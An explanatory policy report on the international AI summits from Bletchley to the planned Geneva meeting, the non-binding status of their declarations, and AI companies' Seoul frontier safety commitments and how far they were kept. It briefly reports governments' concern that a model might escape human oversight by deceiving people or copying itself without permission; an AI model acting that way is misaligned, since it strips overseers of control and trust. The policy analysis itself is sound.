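# International AI Summits, Voluntary Commitments and National Classification of Frontier AI Risk

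## What are the AI summits, and what are they meant to do?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence, and where governments sign joint declarations. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The summits have no founding treaty or fixed membership, and their declarations do not legally bind the governments that sign them.

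Britain convened the first AI summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Later hosts widened the agenda to include jobs, culture, energy use and economic development.

### Frontier AI, and why its risks cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software or summarising a contract, while a narrow one does a single job. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government in 2023, defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes narrow systems with comparable harmful capabilities.

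The word "today's" makes the definition of frontier AI awkward. If it refers to November 2023, many ordinary products now count as frontier AI. People usually take it to mean the current date, so a model stops counting as frontier AI once better models surpass it, even though it can still do the same harm as before.

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), traces the spread of the term "frontier" to a 2023 debate over whether governments should regulate AI models themselves as well as their uses. The most capable models need enormous amounts of computation, roughly four times more each year, so only a few companies can build them. Supporters argued that a government could therefore regulate those few and leave everyone else alone. Critics answered that such rules would concentrate power and direct effort at speculative dangers.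 (Anderljung was first author of a 2023 paper arguing for frontier regulation, so the history comes partly from a participant.) The term stuck despite the criticism, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft named their new industry body the Frontier Model Forum, while the British government renamed its AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

The governments at Bletchley worried about people deliberately misusing models and about models acting against their makers' intentions. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They called many of AI's risks "inherently international in nature" but didn't explain why.

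A company trains a model in one country and sells access to it over the internet in many others. Most people who use the model or could be hurt by its failures therefore live under governments that cannot inspect the developer or order it to stop. Those governments can restrict what the company sells within their borders, which gives a country with a large market much more leverage than a small one. Even Britain, the home of Google DeepMind, has limited leverage because, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, it lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight.

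Models can also cross borders. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge, train it further and remove its safeguards. Some developers publish their weights, and a thief could steal the weights of others. In either case, the copy can be sent abroad as easily as any other file, and no government can recall it.

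The harm can also cross borders. Malicious software written with a model's help will work on any vulnerable machine it can reach, in any country, and an engineered pathogen would spread with travellers. A country that had banned the model outright would therefore gain little protection.

Plenty of AI risks stay within one country. If a hospital's triage software ranks patients badly, it harms that hospital's patients, and national law can deal with the harm. The Declaration claimed only that "many" AI risks are international, and that claim is strongest for frontier AI.

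### How the series began, and where it stands

In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed a summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019, but no summit followed at the time. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the alarm that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 revived the idea. In May 2023, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, they met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI, so the proposal reached him partly from the companies whose products the summit would discuss. Sunak announced the summit in June and chose Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had used some of the first electronic computers in the Second World War.

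The hardest question for the organisers was whether to invite China. Hawks in Sunak's party objected, but his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. A Chinese delegation came and endorsed the Declaration, as did the United States. The participants also agreed to hold further summits.

| Summit | Date | Host | Main document | Declared theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | Safe development of frontier AI |
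| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Seoul Declaration | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Five themes: public-service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| New Delhi | February 2026 (declaration dated 18–19 February) | India | AI Impact Summit Declaration | "Welfare for all, happiness of all" |
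| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates as co-chair | None yet | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

These are the hosts' own themes. Paris's five come from the French foreign ministry's page *AI Action Summit*, New Delhi's motto from the Indian Prime Minister's Office, and Geneva's from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

The number of countries attending and signing has varied with the host and the document. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley text, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The leaders' meeting at Seoul was much smaller. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) lists ten countries and the EU as signatories of the Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU as supporters of a separate statement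 that ministers agreed the next day. China did not sign the Seoul Declaration. The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), and its declaration has by far the longest list of countries. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) names 87, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, along with the EU and a United Nations agency for agricultural development.

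Geneva will host the 2027 summit, and the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced Geneva's turn in New Delhi and named the UAE as the next host. Sharjah 24 also reported the UAE's selection in *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). The interval between summits will have grown from six months, between Bletchley and Seoul, to sixteen months, between New Delhi and Geneva.

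Each host runs its own summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes an informal structure with a host-driven agenda and an improvised secretariat. For the 2027 Geneva summit, the Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of preparations. It expects the main event to cost about six million Swiss francs (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

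### Promises without legal force

A treaty is a written agreement in which states accept duties under international law. Governments negotiate and sign the text, but many treaties bind no one until they are ratified, which often requires a vote in parliament. If a state breaks a treaty, the other parties can demand that it stop and repair the harm, and they can sue if all the states involved accepted a court's authority in advance. These duties are legally binding even though enforcement is often poor.

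A non-binding commitment is a public promise by a state or a company that creates no legal duty. Breaking it may draw protests from other governments and embarrassing press coverage, but it carries no legal penalty. Every declaration in the table is non-binding, and so are the safety promises that AI companies made at Seoul.

The summit declarations are not drafted as binding treaties. Treaties typically use "shall", but at Bletchley the governments "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve", and their text has no clause on ratification, entry into force or the settlement of disputes. The New Delhi text is more explicit, describing both a charter on access to AI and a shared library of safety tools as "voluntary and non-binding" (in the copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade).

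The EU treated the Paris summit's joint statement as a non-binding instrument. Member states had to approve the EU's endorsement before the summit, and the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records their vote under the heading "Approval of an NBI" (non-binding instrument). Voting by correspondence opened on 5 February 2025 and closed the following evening, four days before the summit began, with every delegation in favour. The vote took about a day, whereas ratifying a treaty commonly takes months or years.

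Governments have reason to prefer non-binding statements because they can be agreed quickly, and because rivals who would never accept legal duties to each other can still sign them. At Bletchley, the UK was also unlikely to press its guests for binding rules because it did not want them at home. Shortly before the summit, Sunak told an audience at the Royal Society that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet understood.

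A country can still turn a summit promise into domestic law. That country's statute then creates the duty and sets its scope.

### Who sorts the risks, and who coordinates

Two phrases in the Bletchley Declaration left large questions open. Both appear in the paragraph claiming that AI's risks are inherently international.

In the Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, governments agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. This "could include making, where appropriate, classifications and categorisations of risk" that are "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A country may therefore classify AI risks in its own way, or decide that classifying them is not appropriate. The Declaration has no common scale and no procedure for comparing one country's categories with another's. The governments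 only noted "the relevance of cooperation, where appropriate" on shared principles and codes of conduct.

A risk classification is a rule that sorts AI systems or models into categories and attaches different duties to each. Legislators have two main ways to build one.

Use-based classification sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The same model may face strict rules when an employer uses it to screen job applicants and none when a shop uses it to answer customers' questions. British ministers long favoured this approach, and Ritchie and colleagues quote a 2022 policy paper that put it this way: "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

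Model-based classification sorts models by their capabilities or their training compute, regardless of how they are used. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which only a handful of models had crossed when negotiators proposed it.

A country that assesses AI only by its uses may find nothing to regulate in a newly trained model that another country already places in its most serious category. The smaller group of governments at Seoul addressed this in general terms in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which recognised the importance of "interoperability between AI governance frameworks". This means that countries can accept each other's tests, reports or categories without having identical rules.

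The governments at Bletchley resolved to work together through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". The UK government's text uses the phrase "existing international fora" four times and never follows it with the name of a forum. For frontier AI in particular, the text adds "future international AI Safety Summits" to the list, so the summits were to be one venue among several, with no division of labour between them. Six months later, the Seoul signatories named specific bodies, including the United Nations, the G7 group of rich democracies and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They described the summits, in the UK government's text of that declaration, as a "high-level forum to advance discussion on AI governance". Neither declaration gives any of these bodies, or the summits, the job of leading a response if a frontier model causes harm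 in several countries at once.

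## What do the governments' declarations require of states?

The declarations require very little of states. They have no legal force, and most of their sentences describe nothing that a government could fail to do. The Bletchley and Seoul texts contain a few promises specific enough to check, but the Paris and New Delhi texts contain almost none about the risks of frontier AI.

The verbs in a declaration are the quickest guide to what it requires of states. When governments "resolve" to do something, they make a promise, even if only a political one. When they write that they "could" do something or "should consider" it, they can still choose to do nothing. When they "recognise" or "note" something, they give an opinion.

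Officials revise the declarations well before the leaders arrive, so haste does not explain the vague passages. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), EU delegations discussed drafts of the Paris statement at three meetings in January 2025, and the final version reflected their comments. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft of the New Delhi text from eight days before the first date given for the declaration. It differs from the final version in little more than spelling, grammar and a blank list of endorsers. The UK government (2023) announced the Bletchley agreement on the summit's opening day.

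### The Bletchley Declaration

In the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU "resolve" to do four things: work together so that AI is safe and trustworthy, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks and bring in more countries, support an international network of research on frontier safety, and keep up a global dialogue. None of these promises specifies an amount or a date. A government could claim to be keeping up the dialogue by sending one official to one conference a year. If it pulled out of every joint project, it would have broken its promise, but the others could only complain.

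In the Declaration, the governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. They promised to study the risks but left themselves free to decide whether to act. "Where appropriate" or "as appropriate" occurs five times in the text. The governments never agreed who judges what is appropriate, so each judges for itself.

Much of the rest of the Declaration is opinion, some of it about the duties of AI developers. The governments affirmed that developers of "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The companies did not sign the Declaration and made their own promises in separate documents. The only future date in the text is in its last line, where the governments "look forward to meeting again in 2024",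 which they did in Seoul that May.

### What would breach the sentence on classifying risk?

The sentence that leaves each country free to classify AI risks follows another about regulation in general, and has to be read with it. Together they contain these qualifiers, in order:

- "we recognise": the governments are stating a view, and promise nothing.
- "countries should consider the importance of": what countries should do is think about a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which they may then reject.
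- "could include": classifying risks is one example of what that approach might contain.
- "where appropriate": a country may decide that classification does not suit it.
- "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks": a country that does classify risks can use its own categories.

A country would act consistently with the sentence if it passed no classification, sorted AI by its uses rather than by the underlying models, put every model in its lowest category, or repealed a strict classification because its companies complained. Two countries could even place the same model at opposite ends of their scales and both cite the Declaration in their defence.

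A government would contradict the passage only by refusing to consider the question. If accused of that, it could produce a memo showing that it had considered the question. Even without a memo, it would only have contradicted an opinion it had endorsed, which is less serious than breaking a promise.

The sentence also gave countries no new freedom, since they could already classify AI however they liked. Its purpose was probably diplomatic. In November 2023 the EU was negotiating a law with legally binding risk categories, while the British government was against legislating soon. Both could endorse this wording without conceding that the other was right. Any signatory can also cite it if another calls its categories illegitimate.

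### The two-part agenda

Later in the Declaration, the governments set out a somewhat firmer agenda for frontier risks. They wrote that it "will focus on" two things, and they did not qualify either with "could".

One item on the agenda is to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern", build a shared scientific understanding of them and keep that understanding current as capabilities grow. This task belongs to the group as a whole, and because no country is assigned a share, none can be shown to have neglected its share. A government that blocked the joint work or withdrew its scientists would plainly be acting against the agenda, but one that contributed nothing and read the results could say that it was taking part.

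The practical steps came from Britain. In a statement to Parliament, the government described a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a new AI Safety Institute to test models. The Declaration mentions neither by name.

The other part of the agenda is "building respective risk-based policies across our countries to ensure safety". "Respective" means each country builds its own, and the governments added that their approaches "may differ", again because of national circumstances and legal frameworks. They said these policies include more transparency from developers, ways to measure and test models, and more expertise inside government.

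A signatory with no policy of any kind on frontier risks would fall short of this part of the agenda. The phrase "as appropriate" applies here only to collaborating with other countries, not to building policies. But the standard is very low. A small testing office and a published strategy would probably meet it, and a government with neither could say that it was still building its policies, because there is no deadline.

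The agenda is also in tension with the sentence on classification a few paragraphs earlier, which makes formal categories optional. A risk-based policy treats greater risks more strictly, so someone has to decide which risks are greater. That decision is a classification, even if it is rough and unwritten. The governments did not require states to write it down or share it with each other.

### The Seoul texts

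The Seoul summit produced three texts: the leaders' Declaration, its annex on safety science (the Seoul Statement of Intent), and a ministers' statement that came a day later. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources publishes them together.

The leaders of ten countries and the EU recognised, supported, called for and advocated things, but did not "resolve" to do anything. Their plainest promise was to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of AI governance. They also said they would continue to support the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 drew up in 2023.

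The annex is more concrete about cooperation. It lists steps that "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, creating tests together, and monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents". Because of the word "may", a government that did none of these things would still be consistent with the text. The leaders also wrote that they "intend" to coordinate their efforts to, among other things, "report progress". This is the closest any summit declaration comes to a reporting duty, though the leaders did not say to whom or when they would report.

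The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the most specific of the summit texts. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. At Bletchley, the governments had mentioned biotechnology and "unintended issues of control" in less detail.

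The ministers also wrote that "we recognize our role to establish frameworks" for managing frontier risks in their own jurisdictions. This is weaker than a promise to establish them. Still, a minister who later argued that government had no role in regulating frontier models would contradict the statement, but could defend having no classification by quoting "where appropriate" from the Bletchley Declaration.

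Their firmer promises were about evidence. They resolved to work together on future scientific reports and planned to share test data through their AI safety institutes, again "as appropriate". They also planned to work out at what level a frontier model's risks become severe. Their "ambition" was to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, which is the only deadline for substantive work in any of these declarations.

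The ministers' statement uses the words "we are committed" four times, about supporting AI-driven innovation, making AI resources more widely available, promoting AI education and advancing AI technology. The part on safety instead uses the verbs "encourage", "recognise", "acknowledge" and "plan".

In the Seoul statement, ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep such weapons away from non-state groups. These duties were legally binding long before the summit. A government that broke one would answer for breaking the treaty or the resolution, and the Seoul statement would add embarrassment but no further legal consequence.

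### The Paris statement

Much of the Paris statement describes the summit itself. Participants "have launched" a platform for public-interest AI and "have discussed" AI and energy. States cannot breach these sentences, because they describe what has already happened. Nine countries, including France, Germany, Kenya and India, founded the platform, and the other signatories took on no part of it.

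The statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has one forward-looking sentence on risk, in which the signatories promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue their work on transparency. They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. They do not mention frontier AI, biological weapons or loss of control. The version under the French foreign ministry's name has a note above the statement that limits it to civil uses of AI and describes this as the approach of the earlier summits too.

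The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. This was their easiest promise to check, but UN members had already agreed to it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The statement lists other events as follow-up to the summit, including a summit in Kigali and the 2025 World AI Conference, but assigns no tasks to their organisers.

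Canada's list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the French presidency thought more countries might join. A day after the summit closed, the count had risen to 61, according to the presidency's figure in AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025). China signed, but the United States and Britain did not, more for political reasons than because of any burden in the text.

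### The New Delhi Declaration

The New Delhi Declaration has the most endorsers and discusses danger the least. Neither "risk" nor "safety" appears in the copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, whereas forms of the word "risk" appear more than a dozen times in the Bletchley Declaration. The New Delhi Declaration comes closest to the subject when it states that understanding AI's "potential security aspects remains important". It then acknowledges "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and appropriate policy frameworks.

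The governments wrote that they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, while respecting national sovereignty, and that they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". They did not "resolve" to do anything, and it is hard to think of conduct that would breach either statement.

Most of the Declaration introduces voluntary initiatives across the summit's seven themes. A Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes access to basic AI resources such as infrastructure. The Global AI Impact Commons collects successful uses of AI so that other regions can copy them. An International Network of AI for Science Institutions is meant to pool research capacity, and another platform will share ways of using AI to widen access to services. Guiding principles on retraining workers come with a playbook on workforce development, and principles on resilient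 and energy-efficient AI come with a playbook on infrastructure.

Only the Trusted AI Commons deals mainly with whether AI systems can be trusted. It is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that "all can access and adapt to their contexts", with a voluntary guidance note. It could help a country that has no testing tools of its own, but it does not oblige anyone to run a test or act on a bad result.

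The governments "take note" of most of these initiatives and "recognize the development" of the Trusted AI Commons, but they did not adopt them as their own programmes. In the UN General Assembly's usage, "takes note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The New Delhi summit was not a UN meeting, but its diplomats would have known the convention. A country could endorse the Declaration without joining any of the initiatives. AI companies announced a further set of voluntary commitments at the summit, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed*, and those are also separate from the governments' text.

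The number of endorsers depends on the date. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) quotes the Indian technology ministry as counting 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026, and 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next few days. The embassy's list of 89 includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from before those two joined.

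| Document | Endorsers | Frontier risks named? | Deadline | Reporting duty | Body charged with follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU in November 2023; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes: cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation, loss of control | None | None | None |
| Seoul Declaration, with annex | 10 countries and the EU | Frontier AI mentioned, but no particular risk | None | None; an intention to "report progress" | None |
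| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes: chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit, as an "ambition" | None | None; safety institutes to share methods |
| Paris statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on Canada's list; 61 countries by 12 February 2025 | No | None | None | None; later events listed |
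| New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026; 91 by 24 February | No | None | None | None |

### How lawyers tell a treaty from a political text

International lawyers first ask whether the governments intended to bind themselves in law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that clarifies and develops international law, is preparing guidance on how to determine this. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented five draft conclusions from the Commission's drafting committee. They describe a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that does not "as such" create rights or obligations under international law.

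The simplest evidence that a text is not binding is a clause in which the governments say so. The committee considers such a clause "normally sufficient", but other parts of the text, such as a procedure for settling legal disputes, can contradict it. If there is no such clause, lawyers weigh all the evidence, including how the governments came to adopt the text and what they did afterwards. The Commission has not yet agreed on a full list of indicators.

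A document's title does not settle its legal status. Fife points out that a paper labelled "memorandum of understanding" still needs a full analysis, and cites a dispute between Somalia and Kenya. In 2017 the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum between those two states, which had a clause on its entry into force, was a binding treaty. In 2025 the court found that a document titled "Convention", which Gabon had relied on against Equatorial Guinea, was not a treaty with legal force between them.

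A text's wording and registration both help to show whether it is a treaty. Treaties typically use "shall" and usually refer to "parties", while political texts tend to refer to "participants". The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, and a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body, including the court. Kenya had registered its memorandum with Somalia, which helped to show that it regarded the memorandum as a treaty. But registration is not conclusive, since governments sometimes neglect to register treaties, and registering a political text does not make it a treaty.

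On this approach, the summit declarations are clearly political. They lack the usual treaty clauses, and in New Delhi the governments called themselves "participants". The circumstances also support this reading. The Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), a register entry for an EU document, shows that the EU treated the New Delhi text as a "non-binding instrument", as it had the Paris statement. One list of Paris signatories includes, alongside governments, the AI company Hugging Face and a European consumer group, private bodies of a kind that do not ordinarily become parties to treaties.

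None of the declarations states that the whole document is non-binding. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) summarises the New Delhi text as non-binding by its own terms, but the governments applied that word to particular initiatives and to "guidelines and principles". The lack of a general clause matters little, since some members of the drafting committee warned against inferring that a text is binding merely because it doesn't say otherwise.

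A non-binding text can still have some legal relevance, which is why the committee included the words "as such". Governments remain bound by the rest of international law when they carry out such a text, a country can give it force in domestic law, and lawyers may cite it when they interpret a treaty. The summit declarations would be weak support for interpreting a treaty. The Seoul ministers connected frontier models with biological weapons, but their 27 countries are a small share of the more than 180 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and cannot settle its meaning for the others.

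### Is a vague text worth signing?

The case against these declarations is that governments get credit for acting on AI risk without having to do anything, and nobody can later show that they failed because they never agreed on what would count as success. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi Declaration. Analysts had expected none, partly because the promises at the three earlier summits were vague. Nolan described the week in New Delhi as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

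Defenders reply that the vague wording got both the United States and China to sign. Ritchie and colleagues call Bletchley the first major international declaration on AI safety that both countries signed. The two countries lead the development of frontier AI, so a precise agreement without one of them would leave out many important frontier models. Defenders see a vague text as a first step, and think governments can add detail once they are used to meeting.

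The later summits only partly support this reply. The Seoul ministers added detail within seven months, but China did not sign. This is consistent with the idea that more precise texts attract fewer signatories, but it hardly proves it, because the text gives no reason for China's absence. Paris is a harder case for the defenders. Vague wording may make it easier for rivals to sign, but the United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, even though it asked almost nothing of anyone on frontier risks.

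The United States and China have both endorsed two summit declarations, at Bletchley and in New Delhi, but the Bletchley text is more useful. In it, both governments agreed that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, and that humans might have trouble controlling them. Neither can now easily dismiss those dangers as the other side's propaganda, and diplomats who want to discuss them can start from agreed language. That has some value even if no one has to act on it, and governments do sometimes keep political promises. The New Delhi text contains no statement about frontier risks.

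## What did AI companies promise at the summits, and did they keep it?

At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish a plan for managing severe risks, and to hold back any model they could not make safe enough. Four more joined later, and twelve of the twenty had published a plan by December 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their versions of the promise to hold models back, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

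At Bletchley, four leading developers had made a smaller promise, to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico story from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

### The Seoul commitments, step by step

The companies called their promises the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies, has eight numbered paragraphs. Each company promised to:

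1. Assess the risks of its frontier models across their whole life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models are to them.
3. Explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights from thieves.
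4. Write down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go on developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.
5. Keep investing in better ways to do all this.
6. Give named roles the responsibility and resources to carry it out.
7. Tell the public how it is doing so, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
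8. Explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in judging its risks, "if at all".

The companies had to show how they had done this by publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025.

The strongest promise is in the fourth paragraph, where the companies say that, "in the extreme", they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can find no safeguards that keep its risks below the thresholds. They made no exception for cost or for what a competitor might do. No government promised anything comparable in the summit declarations.

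Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how the scheme is supposed to work. The company's framework set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before the launch, Anthropic's tests could not clearly rule out that the model had reached this threshold. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic switched on stronger protections as a precaution before launching the model, guarding the weights more closely and making the model harder to trick into giving forbidden answers.

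### What each company decides for itself

The companies left the most important decision, where to set the thresholds, to themselves. They said "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", should have input. But no government has to approve a threshold, and the companies did not agree on a common minimum.

The summit commitments did not settle what kind of threshold to use. A company could limit the risk directly, for instance by requiring that the chance of its model contributing to a thousand deaths stay below one in a million per year. That is the most principled approach, but nobody can measure such a chance reliably. Most companies instead use capability thresholds, which describe dangerous capabilities that testers can look for in a model.

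*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the companies' wording. It was published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and first proposed such frameworks. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons is "meaningful" help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, wrote of enabling someone with only introductory biology. Meta's framework at the time committed it to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Read literally, this might let Meta continue developing a dangerous model because a rival's model was already as dangerous.

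The companies also disagree about how much harm counts. The Future of Life Institute's comparison shows that OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars. Anthropic uses more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in the framework it wrote to comply with new laws, and a far more extreme threshold in its older voluntary policy. These figures define which disasters a company is trying to prevent, but not how likely a disaster has to be before the company stops.

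Each company also runs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. It may change its approach later if it tells the public and gives reasons.

### The early scorecards

The deadline passed on 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, announced its grades for the sixteen original signatories. Ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six companies received an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises The Midas Project's tracker as showing that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

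"Fully met" is generous, because a company could apparently earn it by covering everything on the list without covering it well. The best grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

Zhang and colleagues later found that eight of the twenty signatories had not published a safety framework. They included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, now Z.ai; MiniMax; and 01.AI). The names of the other five come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published frameworks. Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published no framework, while IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting the IBM and Samsung documents as safety frameworks would leave six signatories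 without one.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed domestic safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance and pledged to assess models before release. But a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI, reported by Zhang and colleagues, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

Counting published frameworks also flatters the companies that did publish. METR checked which elements each of the twelve frameworks contained in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. So fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had a published framework with capability thresholds and both kinds of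 stopping rule. (Seoul did allow other types of threshold, so a framework without capability thresholds could still comply.)

The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of good practices, such as testing by outside experts and protecting model weights. The list matches almost item for item the eight voluntary commitments that AI companies began making to the White House in July 2023. Ten companies signed both, so the best study of the White House commitments is useful here too.

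*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored sixteen companies on them. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero.

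Wang and colleagues measured how much companies had disclosed, so the zeros are a lower bound on how much they had done. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a company might well keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some of the sixteen largely do not develop models, so the commitment to protect weights hardly suited them. The researchers mainly complained that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough, fit each company's role, and let the public check compliance.

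### Where the signatories stand in late 2026

The early scorecards are out of date for the largest companies, most of which have rewritten their frameworks. For the smaller companies, METR's December 2025 list is the latest full count.

| Signatory | Framework | Position as of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | June 2026 |
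| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | June 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (April 2026) | June 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | June 2026 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | Published | December 2025 |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents, but no framework for severe risks from frontier models | December 2025 |
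| Mistral, Z.ai | None | June 2026 |
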